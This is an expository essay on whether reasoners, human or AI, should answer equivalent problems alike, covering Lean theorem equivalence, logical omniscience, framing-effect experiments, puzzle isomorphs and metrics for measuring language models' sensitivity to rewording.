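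Proofs in Lean raise both difficulties. Lean turns a theorem into a list of assumptions and a goal. A proof is a sequence of commands, called tactics, that transform the list until no goal remains. Some tactics discard information. Olejniczak and colleagues give the example of a tactic that weakens x > 1 to x > 0. Applying it to the assumption would turn the true theorem "If x > 1, then x² > x" into "If x > 0, then x² > x", which is false when x = 1. The problem would then be unsolvable, because no tactic can restore the lost information.

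Olejniczak and colleagues describe such steps with a "rewriting category". A category consists of objects and arrows between them. One can chain arrows, and each object has an arrow to itself that does nothing, but an arrow need not have an inverse. In a rewriting category, the objects are theorem statements, and an arrow from T to T′ is a sequence of tactics that turns T into T′. Putting those tactics before a proof of T′ gives a proof of T.

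Their definition of equivalent statements requires arrows in both directions:

T ~ T′ if there is an arrow from T to T′ and an arrow from T′ to T.

The two arrows don't have to undo each other step by step. If s(T) is the probability that a prover, meaning a system that writes proofs, succeeds on T, success invariance becomes

s(T) = s(T′) whenever T ~ T′.

Whether a prover meets this condition depends on which tactics supply the arrows. If only renaming variables is permitted, few statements are equivalent and the condition is weak. Permitting more kinds of steps can merge equivalence classes and make the condition stronger. The strongest condition comes from a category that Olejniczak and colleagues call R*, which has an arrow for every logically valid argument that reduces one statement to another. They describe invariance under R* as the ideal, but use smaller categories because nobody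 can list all the arrows of R*.

### When all theorems become one problem

Taken literally, that ideal is too strong. An argument from T to T′ must prove T assuming T′. If T is a theorem, one can prove it without using the assumption. The same works in the other direction if T′ is a theorem. All theorems therefore belong to one equivalence class, and a prover with success invariance would have to prove the hardest of them as easily as "1 + 1 = 2". Restricting the arrows to Lean's tactics does not help. One standard tactic replaces the goal with any other statement, as long as the user proves the old goal from the new one, and this proof may ignore the new statement.

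Yu and colleagues illustrate the collapse with the statement "1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true". The theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. Lean now has proofs of both sides, so it also has a proof that they are equivalent.

This is a practical problem for people who use language models to translate mathematics into Lean. The obvious way to check a model's translation against a trusted one is to test whether each implies the other, but this test can accept unrelated statements. BEq+, a program that searches for proofs in both directions, accepted 94–96% of the logically equivalent but unrelated pairs that Yu and colleagues chose. Better provers make this problem worse. Li and colleagues asked a language model for proofs in both directions, and under two of their four prompts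 it succeeded on about two in five pairs that did not express the same claim.

One could require the argument from T to T′ to actually use T′, but this is difficult to check. Li and colleagues found a proof that included the assumed statement without needing it. They and Yu's group therefore each defined a relation stricter than logical equivalence that still allows some rewording.

Yu and colleagues compare statements part by part. If two theorems have assumptions, their assumptions must be equivalent, and so must their conclusions, under the same matching of variables. If neither has assumptions, the quantities on each side of an equation or inequality must match. This rule separates 1 + 1 = 2 from Fermat's Last Theorem. It also separates a < b from a + 1 < b + 1, and "If P, then Q" from "If not Q, then not P", which many mathematicians would treat as the same claim. But the rule still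 equates some different theorems. For example, "If x > 0, then 1 + 1 = 2" and "If x > 0, then 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime" count as the same. Their assumptions are identical, and their conclusions are equivalent because Lean can prove each of them outright. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a finer rule could also compare the structure inside each part.

Li and colleagues instead list the steps that may lead from one statement to the other:

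- rearranging the logic without adding or losing any of the basic claims;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Lean's mathematical library;
- changing variables, for example by filling in a particular value;
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and".

The last two kinds of step may be irreversible, so Li and colleagues require a chain of steps in each direction. On a benchmark of translated statements, their search program accepted no wrong pairs and found 65.6% of the right ones. The relation depends on the assumption that the library's equations link only statements that mathematicians regard as similar in meaning, which they admit is not true everywhere in the library.

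### Logical omniscience

Philosophers met the same difficulty in the theory of knowledge. In the standard account, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work in 1962, someone knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that their knowledge leaves open. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so the account implies that everyone knows all of mathematics, along with every consequence of anything else they know. This is called the problem of logical omniscience. In fact, mathematicians in 1900 knew the basic axioms of arithmetic but not whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true.

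The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if it can apply to one of two necessarily equivalent statements and not to the other. Knowledge and difficulty both seem to be such concepts. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is easy to prove and Fermat's Last Theorem is hard, although the two are necessarily equivalent. If we put them in one class and expect equal success on both, we ignore this difference in difficulty.

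But a rule can also separate problems too finely. Bjerring and Schwarz point out that after Euclid discovered that there are infinitely many primes, he did not make a further discovery when he realised that the number of primes is infinite. If every difference in wording made a new problem, invariance would require nothing. Ideally, the rule would lie between identical wording and logical equivalence.

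Undecidability is another reason not to use logical equivalence as the criterion. Olejniczak and colleagues note that the equivalence of programs or logical formulas is largely undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case. No machine could therefore answer two formulas alike exactly when they are equivalent. The usual workaround is to apply a fixed set of rewriting rules until each statement reaches a standard form, and then compare the forms. Statements with the same form are equivalent, but some equivalent statements end up with different forms. *Invariant Logic* (Lowry, 1988) describes an early system of a related kind, which analyzed a problem's symmetries and produced an abstract description in which they were collapsed.

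### What a limited reasoner owes

These difficulties suggest a more modest norm, which requires a reasoner with limited time and memory to be invariant only under transformations it can easily recognise. Such a reasoner would have to treat a problem about Anna's pens the same as one about Maria's, but it could not be blamed for finding Fermat's Last Theorem harder than 1 + 1 = 2. This norm is attractive but faces three problems.

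One is that cheap steps add up. Consider these ways of asking the same question about x:

1. Which x satisfy x² − 6x + 8 = 0?
2. Which x satisfy x² − 6x + 9 = 1?
3. Which x satisfy (x − 3)² = 1?
4. Which x satisfy x − 3 = 1 or x − 3 = −1?
5. Which x satisfy x = 4 or x = 2?

Anyone who knows some algebra can see that each question is equivalent to the next, and question 5 contains its own answer. A pupil who can answer question 5 but not question 1 must therefore be able to answer one question in some neighbouring pair but not the other. Longer chains connect very hard problems to their solutions, so a reasoner that was invariant at every easy step could solve them all.

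Bjerring and Schwarz use such chains to argue that no satisfactory intermediate rule exists for sameness of meaning. Sorting statements into classes with the same meaning requires a transitive relation, and "obviously equivalent" is not transitive. Dividing a long chain into classes means cutting it somewhere, perhaps between statements 10 and 11. Statements 1 and 10 then count as the same while 10 and 11 do not, although 10 and 11 are more obviously equivalent. Making the boundary vague doesn't remove the problem.

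The norm can be kept if we drop equivalence classes and exact equality, and require only that an easy step change the probability of success by no more than a small amount. With a tolerance of one percentage point per step, a reasoner's success rate could fall from 90% to 30% over 60 steps without breaking the rule, but not after a single renaming. Bjerring and Schwarz allow for something similar in the theory of meaning, where one could study which sentences say the same thing without assigning each a content.

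The norm also depends on the reasoner. Gottlob Frege proposed that two sentences have the same content if nobody could regard one as true and the other as false. Bjerring and Schwarz reply that this depends on who is judging. A teacher sees at once that x = ln y and y = eˣ are equivalent, while a student may wonder whether they are. On this view, a reasoner so confused that it recognised no equivalences would not have to treat any two formulations alike. To avoid this, the standard has to be what a competent reasoner could recognise, which will differ between a school test and a research problem.

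The third difficulty is that a reasoner usually sees only one of the two statements. "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 43 × 47" and "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,021" are the same problem, and anyone who has both can confirm this with a single multiplication. But someone who has only the second must factor 2,021, and with much larger primes this becomes impractical. The work needed to convert the given statement into a convenient form therefore matters more than the work needed to compare the two statements, and it may be far greater.

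Larkin and Simon call the stricter relation needed here computational equivalence. Two representations are computationally equivalent if they contain the same information and any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. Simon's example is a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line dividing it into two squares and another running from corner to corner. To find out whether the lines cross inside the rectangle, one could write a proof from the axioms of geometry, solve two equations, or draw the figure and look. The information is the same in each case, but for most people the proof is the hardest and the drawing the easiest.

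Computational equivalence depends on the reasoner's skills as well as on the statements. Larkin and Simon observe that spoken Serbian and Croatian are almost identical, yet readers used to one alphabet struggled with newspapers in the other. Their difficulty came from lack of practice with the letters rather than poor reasoning about the news. Similarly, a model that fails on a familiar problem in unusual notation may lack fluency in the notation, and only a separate test of that fluency can show whether it does.

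### Why a stated detail may matter

Even a competent reader with plenty of time may have good reason to respond to an added detail. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to be relevant and to say no more than the conversation needs. People who write school problems mostly meet this expectation, so pupils learn that the facts in a problem are there to be used. They can then reasonably take an added detail as a sign that the answer depends on it.

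Suppose someone adds to the pens problem that two of the pens Anna keeps no longer write. "How many pens does Anna have left?" could mean all her pens, which gives 7, or only the pens that work, which gives 5. Assume a reader would give the second meaning a 10% chance without the remark. Assume also that people asking about working pens would mention the broken ones 90% of the time, and people asking about all the pens would do so only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the remark raises the chance that the question is about working pens to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two-thirds. Whoever added the remark may have meant it as a distractor, but a reader who answers 5 has interpreted the question sensibly.

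This defence works only if some plausible reading makes the detail matter. No ordinary reading of "How many pens does Anna have left?" depends on their length, so a reader who subtracts the two short pens has made a mistake, even if they did so because they expected the detail to be relevant. The defence is also weaker when the reader knows that some details may be irrelevant, as in an exam that warns of this. It fails for a formal problem such as a mixed-integer program, where the constraints have a fixed meaning and x + y ≤ 8 adds nothing to x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, whatever the reason for including it.

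## Are people irrational when wording changes their choices?

The best-known evidence that wording changes people's choices comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two plans for fighting it. They described the plans to one group in terms of people saved and to the other in terms of people dying.

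| Version | Sure plan | Gamble | Chose the sure plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains (152 people) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Losses (155 people) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two sure plans have the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. A reasonable person could choose either the sure plan or the gamble, but if wording made no difference, about the same share of each group should have chosen the sure plan. Sampling error aside, the gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of such students would choose differently depending on which version they received. This is a framing effect, a change in people's choices caused by a change in how the options are described.

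Tversky and Kahneman explained this reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar counts for less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives a curve that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted, on which a gain of x is worth x^0.88. Saving 200 people is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure plan looks better. In the other version, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses extra weight, but the curve alone is enough to produce the reversal.

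### The case for description invariance

Prospect theory describes how people choose without justifying their choices. Tversky and Kahneman held that rational preferences should not reverse when the description of the options changes, just as the taller of two mountains should not look shorter when the viewer moves. The comparison is persuasive only if one option really is better for the chooser, as one mountain really is taller.

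They had a stronger argument that does not depend on this assumption. They asked 150 people to make two choices side by side. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3% did the opposite. But adding up the outcomes shows that the popular pair is worse:

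- The sure gain with the gamble on the loss gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.
- The gamble on the gain with the sure loss gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

When Tversky and Kahneman offered these combined bets to another 86 people, all of them chose the second. So most people chose the worse pair when they had to add up the bets themselves, but nobody chose it when the totals were shown. The results were similar when people played for real money.

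### How large is the effect?

Later studies have repeatedly found the effect, though usually a smaller one. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples. The difference between groups, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.60, about half of the 1.13 in the original experiment. By Kühberger's conversion, this is like the difference between 36% and 64% of people making a given choice. The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the samples, and its size varied across samples no more than chance would predict.

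Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) found a framing effect of d = 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*). The effect differed clearly between countries and was smaller among people who already knew the problem.

Kühberger also reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. The typical gap is therefore closer to 22 points than to 50. Journals tend to favour positive results, which can inflate such averages, but a later meta-analysis that corrected for this still found a d of 0.52. Framing effects on moral judgements look less secure. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 109 articles, found a d of 0.50 that fell to 0.22 after a similar correction.

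### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

The psychologist David Mandel questions whether the two versions describe the same plans. Someone with £30 in her purse can truthfully say she has £10 to lend, because people often use a number to mean "at least" that many. If readers understand "200 people will be saved" this way, the sure plan might save 250 or 300. If they understand "400 people will die" as "at least 400", it might save only 100 or 150. A reader who wanted to save as many people as possible on average would then choose the sure plan in the first version and the gamble in the second.

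Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the sure gain and 26% the sure loss. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved. But he had only about 38 people per version, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration, and among 250 of his students, 63% chose the sure gain and 25% the sure loss.

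In another experiment, Mandel found the effect among people who took the numbers as minimums but not among those who took them as exact. This supports his account, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of every outcome, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Several earlier studies had found that this eliminated the effect, but most were small. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested many combinations of full and partial descriptions on 1,697 American adults, using four scenarios involving human lives, crops, money and animals.

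| What the descriptions mention | Chose the gamble: gains | Chose the gamble: losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the sure outcome, all of the gamble (the usual wording) | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Everything | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Gains: good half of the sure outcome, bad half of the gamble. Losses: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Gains: bad half of the sure outcome, good half of the gamble. Losses: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% |

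Mentioning only one of a gamble's two possible outcomes can greatly enlarge the framing effect or reverse it, depending on which outcome is mentioned. These extreme results are weak evidence of irrationality, because someone who reads only that there is a 2/3 chance of saving nobody has to guess what happens otherwise. Full descriptions remove the need to guess, and they reduced the gap in choices between wordings from about 24 points to 10. Missing information therefore seems to explain more than half of the usual effect, but not all of it.

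DeKay's best explanation for the rest is that "not saved" sounds milder than "die", and "do not die" sounds weaker than "saved". The fully described sure plan therefore seems slightly good in the "saved" version and slightly bad in the "die" version. This is a plausible cause of the different choices, but it doesn't justify them, because both versions list the same outcomes.

Mandel's objection also doesn't obviously apply to some of the money problems in Tversky and Kahneman's paper. In one, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose in advance whether they would then get a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. 74% chose the $30. Another group chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the same bets, because 80% of 25% is 20%, but only 42% chose the $30. The two-stage description made the $30 seem certain when it wasn't.

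### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener may learn something from one description that they would not learn from a logically equivalent one. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) call this information leakage. A glass that is half full is also half empty, but speakers are more likely to say "half empty" if it was full before. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they more often handed over the one that had been full. A listener who draws conclusions from the phrase is therefore using a regularity in how people speak.

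An experiment about basketball suggests that such conclusions can produce a framing effect on their own. People valued a player more when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed lower. A third group read both figures for the player, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They valued him more if the guess came from someone who had read "made", although their own description of him was neutral. In a follow-up, people who knew a lot about basketball responded much less to the wording, presumably because they already knew what was typical. The wording of a medical problem affected them as much as it affected anyone else.

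This is a good defence of people who respond to a doctor's or a salesman's choice of words. It works less well for the disease problem, which describes both plans in the same terms. Leakage would justify the usual choices only if describing the plans by lives saved were a sign that the sure plan is better, and describing them by deaths were a sign that the gamble is better. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this.

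### When neither option is better

Sher and McKenzie defend choices in the disease problem differently. Description invariance usually rests on the assumption that rational preferences are complete, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or values both exactly equally. Their paper *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* rejects this assumption. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without having a precise price at which buying it and keeping the money would be equally good.

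Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If someone is exactly indifferent between saving 200 people for certain and taking the gamble, raising the 200 to 201 should make them prefer the sure plan. Someone who cares both about guaranteeing some survivors and about giving everyone a chance, and has no fixed way to weigh one against the other, might remain just as undecided. They could choose the sure plan under one wording and the gamble under the other without ever choosing the worse option, just as someone asked twice for a prime above 10 could correctly answer 11 the first time and 13 the second.

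But choices that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose this person is a health minister who has adopted a plan certain to save 201 people. An adviser describes the plan as one in which 399 people will die, and the minister switches to the gamble. Another adviser then uses lives saved to compare the gamble with a plan certain to save 200, and the minister switches to that plan. Neither switch goes against the minister's preferences, but the minister has replaced a plan that saves 201 people with one that saves 200.

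McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can be bad in combination, and they cite a problem like the paired bets on gains and losses. But they argue that people often stick with an arbitrary first choice when they make related decisions, which protects them from this kind of loss. If so, people with incomplete preferences can be excused for letting the wording decide a single choice, but not for making a series of choices that ignores their earlier ones.

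### What the choosers think

Kahneman and Tversky also cited the reactions of the people who made the choices, writing in 1984 that respondents who gave conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but they reported no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Frisch in 1993. Among people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording, 69% in one experiment and 47% in the other agreed that the two versions should be treated the same.

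McKenzie and colleagues then showed both versions to each participant. The sure plan was chosen by 71% in the gain version and 55% in the loss version, and about a fifth of participants changed their choice between versions. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who had changed rated responding differently to the two versions at 1.3 on average, compared with 0.1 for the others. Reading arguments for and against description invariance barely changed the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a question about the arguments.

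These ratings weaken the claim that people who violate description invariance are failing by their own standards. They don't refute description invariance itself, because people can approve of a bad habit.

### Agamemnon's choice

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defended a bolder view in 2022. He argued that a rational person can rank an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that they describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy whose fleet cannot sail unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

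- Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- Agamemnon prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

In Bermúdez's example, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, because they would form a circle if the two descriptions were interchangeable. If he is right, rational preferences can violate extensionality, also called description invariance.

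Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that these are general preferences, which apply only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea in general can consistently choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Similarly, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter and still decide, all things considered, that he must sacrifice her. That final judgement is about a single act, however it is described, so it does not violate extensionality.

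Lau's reply works if Agamemnon can reach a final judgement. He may be unable to if his duties as king and father conflict and he has no principle for weighing them. Sher and McKenzie discuss a similar conflict, Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. They argue that someone in such a position has to look at the choice from both points of view to understand what is at stake. For Agamemnon, this would be a reason to consider both descriptions, but not to let his decision depend on which one a messenger happens to use. Most participants in disease experiments see only one version, so their choices are poor evidence of the flexible thinking that Bermúdez admires.

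### Discs, monsters and globes

Disputes about framing are hard to settle partly because nobody can say which plan is right, a difficulty that puzzles avoid. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves three discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time. Only the top disc on a peg can move, and it can never go on a smaller one. Herbert Simon, John Hayes and Kenneth Kotovsky rewrote this puzzle as stories about three monsters with three globes.

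In one story, the monsters pass the globes around. A monster with more than one globe may pass on only the largest, and may not give it to a monster who holds a larger one. The monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the discs, with the order of sizes reversed. In another story, each monster keeps its own globe and makes it shrink or grow. If several monsters hold globes of the same size, only the largest of those monsters may change its globe, and no monster may change its globe to the size of one that a larger monster holds. Here the monsters correspond to the discs and the three possible globe sizes to the pegs.

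These puzzles are problem isomorphs, meaning that each position and legal move in one has exactly one counterpart in the other. Every version has 27 positions, but people took about twice as long when the globes changed size as when the monsters passed them around. In 1985 the three researchers reported that the hardest versions took 16 times as long on average as the easiest.

The difference in time comes from the work each version demands. It reveals no inconsistency in what people believe, because those who solve both versions give correct solutions to both. A solver can check whether a monster may pass on a globe by picturing who is holding what, but checking a change of size means remembering two sets of sizes and comparing them while imagining one of them changed. People spent most of the extra time exploring, and once they could plan two moves ahead, they finished quickly.

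In Larkin and Simon's terms, the puzzles contain the same information but are not computationally equivalent. A solver could in principle translate the harder story into discs and pegs, but finding the translation is difficult. Someone who fails to find it has not broken any rule of reasoning. With a ten-minute limit, more people would fail the harder version, and an observer who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that they had not understood the rules.

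### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a less clear-cut case in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually no more than about one person in ten gets this right, and a common mistake is to choose E and 4.

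In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version about drinking. The cards represented a person drinking beer, a person drinking cola, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. The rule was that anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while nobody solved the version with letters and numbers.

The two versions differ in task as well as setting. Wason asked whether a rule was true, whereas Griggs and Cox asked who might be breaking a rule that everyone accepted. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice in Wason's version can be sensible if people treat the cards as a sample from a larger set. For example, to test whether a rare gene causes a rare disease, examining patients with the disease is more useful than examining healthy people, almost all of whom will lack the gene.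 This defence fits poorly with instructions that limit the rule to the four cards.

Students who pick out the 16-year-old can evidently recognise what would break a rule, so their failure with letters and numbers shows only that they do not apply this principle to unfamiliar material. But anyone who chooses E and 4, and understands that the rule covers just those four cards, has given a wrong answer, even if limited attention explains the mistake. Someone who struggles with the monsters and globes, by contrast, may need only more time.

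## How is sensitivity to wording measured?

Someone who has just worked out how many pens Anna has left will recognise the problem if only the name changes to Maria. Experimenters therefore often give each wording to a different group of people, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the disease problem. A language model keeps nothing between separate queries, so researchers can give it every wording of every problem and compare its answers to the different wordings of each one.

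*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) took a method from software engineering, checking that related inputs give related outputs, and applied it to language systems. Its tool, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which change an input in a way that should not affect the answer and count how often the answer changes. When one test replaced the place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial system changed its classification of the tweet as positive, negative or neutral in 20.8% of cases. Invariance tests do not need an answer key, but most tests of reasoning use one to tell whether a changed answer is better or worse.

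### Choosing and rewording the problems

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) uses 103 theorems from Lean's mathematical library, each already checked by computer to be true. Thomas and Thomas turned the theorems into English questions and asked nine models to answer TRUE or FALSE. Their main results come from 50 of the theorems, and they later extended the test to all 103.

The number of problems limits what a test can detect. If a model meets some standard on about three-quarters of the problems, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 percentage points either way with 50 problems, 8 points with 100 and 6 points with 200. Testing more wordings of the same 50 problems does not make up for having too few problems.

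Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o paraphrase each theorem in up to eight ways. The table shows how often, on average, four of the models gave the wrong answer to each kind of paraphrase in the 50-theorem set.

| Kind of paraphrase | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| New connective | "If and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Unpacked definition | "Prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors" | 8.7% |
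| Reversed comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Other mathematical terms | The same fact in a different mathematical register | 7.3% |
| Words and syntax | A synonym replaces a word | 5.3% |
| Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
| Quantifier | "Every number" becomes "any number" | 4.0% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0% |

Results for different kinds of change should be reported separately, because an overall average depends on the mix of changes tested. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points of accuracy under the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos or deleted words, but only 0.4 points under the most harmful paraphrase. They suggest that the paraphrases may have made questions easier, because the language model that wrote them may have standardised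 the wording.

Researchers can also vary the size of the change. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used the 100 school arithmetic problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Golsefid asked a model to alter the problems at five levels of severity, then assigned most of the results to levels by how much of the text had changed, because a request for a heavy paraphrase may produce a light one. A model's "collapse point" is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. None of the four models had a collapse point for paraphrases. The amount of changed text is a rough guide to severity, though, since replacing "at most" with "fewer than" changes few characters but can change the answer.

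### Checking that the problem is still the same

Rewordings need checking before use. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had one model write the rewordings and two others judge whether they kept the meaning. They also discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original. People who checked 1,072 pairs agreed with the automatic verdicts 97–98% of the time. Golsefid rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates using checks that included whether the numbers were preserved.

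If 2% of rewordings are faulty and each problem has seven rewordings, about 13% of the problems will have at least one faulty rewording. Under a measure that requires a correct answer to every wording, a model could be marked wrong on all of those problems.

Two annotators checked 30 of FormInv's paraphrases, including 15 with new connectives, and found that seven of those 15 (47%) had changed the theorem's meaning. One theorem states that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o paraphrased this as saying that a number divides the sum of two numbers "exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. A model that correctly answered FALSE was marked wrong. Removing the seven faulty paraphrases cut the failure rate for new connectives from 22.2% to about 11%. The 47% comes from only 15 paraphrases of the most error-prone kind,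 and the annotators agreed only moderately before discussing their differences.

Thomas and Thomas also propose an automatic audit that flags a paraphrase when most models fail on it after answering the original correctly. They applied it to MathCheck, a published benchmark that includes reworded arithmetic problems, and it flagged 4 of 129 groups. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second to last among the four models they tested. The scores were so close that a few problems determined the whole ranking. Before the audit, the models had solved 123, 122, 121 and 120 groups, and GPT-4o lost three of its 122 while the others lost none.

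The audit can also mistake a hard rewording for a faulty one. One flagged rewording replaced 0.5 hours a day with 30 minutes a day, and all four models answered 2,100 instead of 35 because they did not convert the units. If the problem still gave its rate per hour, the rewording was valid. Dropping such items favours models that share the majority's mistakes over a model that avoids them.

The audit also misses errors. Thomas and Thomas read 40 MathCheck groups themselves and found four other faulty rewordings that it had not flagged. In one, "2 less than 4 times" Grace's weight had become a confusing series of doublings that gives 998 instead of 498, yet the models still gave the answer in the key. The 4 in 129 is therefore a count of suspicious cases, not an estimate of how many rewordings are wrong.

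### Separating wording from chance

The next step is to run each wording several times, because a model may answer the same text differently on different runs. Let p and q be its chances of answering two wordings of a problem correctly. If it answers each wording once, the probability that exactly one answer is right is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the model answers the same wording twice, its answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for one wording and 2q(1 − q) for the other. Subtracting the average of these two from the expression above leaves (p − q)². The extra disagreement between wordings is therefore zero when the wording makes no difference, even if the model's answers vary from run to run. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.55, answers to different wordings disagree 45.5% of the time, and repeated answers to the same wording disagree 29.5% of the time on average. The difference is 16 percentage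 points, which equals (0.95 − 0.55)².

Faghih and colleagues made this comparison with four models on three benchmarks, running seven wordings of each problem five times. Results differed more between wordings than between repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its results could rarely differ. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's results differed between repeated runs 6.6% of the time and between wordings 17.2% of the time. By the formula above, the extra 10.6 points correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 33 points between the chances of success on two wordings.

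Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs with the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, even when the model always chose the most likely token. With different wordings, the figure was up to 16.4%.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* is one of several works that split the variation in scores into separate sources.

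The 2026 paper distinguishes variation between problems, between wordings and between repeated runs. Averaging over a hundred runs of one wording reduces only the last of these, so it gives a precise score for that wording alone.

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once. Their brittleness score is the share of the variation in correctness that occurs within problems rather than between them, and it was roughly half for most of the open models they tested. A model that was right 80% of the time on every wording of every problem would score close to 100%, even though wording had no effect on it. They acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound on the effect of wording.

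### Turning answers into measures

Suppose a model answers ten problems, each in its original wording and in three rewordings.

| Number of problems | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
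| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% | 90% |

Let y(i, j) be 1 if the model answers wording j of problem i correctly and 0 otherwise, where j = 0 is the original wording. Let n be the number of problems, a(j) the accuracy on wording j, and p(i) the share of wordings of problem i that the model answers correctly.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | a(0) − a(j) | 0, 20 and −10 points |
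| Flip rate | Number of problems with y(i, 0) = 1 and y(i, j) = 0, divided by n | 10%, 30% and 0% |
| Worst-case accuracy | Smallest a(j) | 60% |
| Consistency rate | Number of problems with y(i, j) = 1 for every j, divided by n | 50% |
| Invariance gap of a problem | √(p(i)(1 − p(i))) | 0, 0.43 or 0.5, with a mean of 0.18 |
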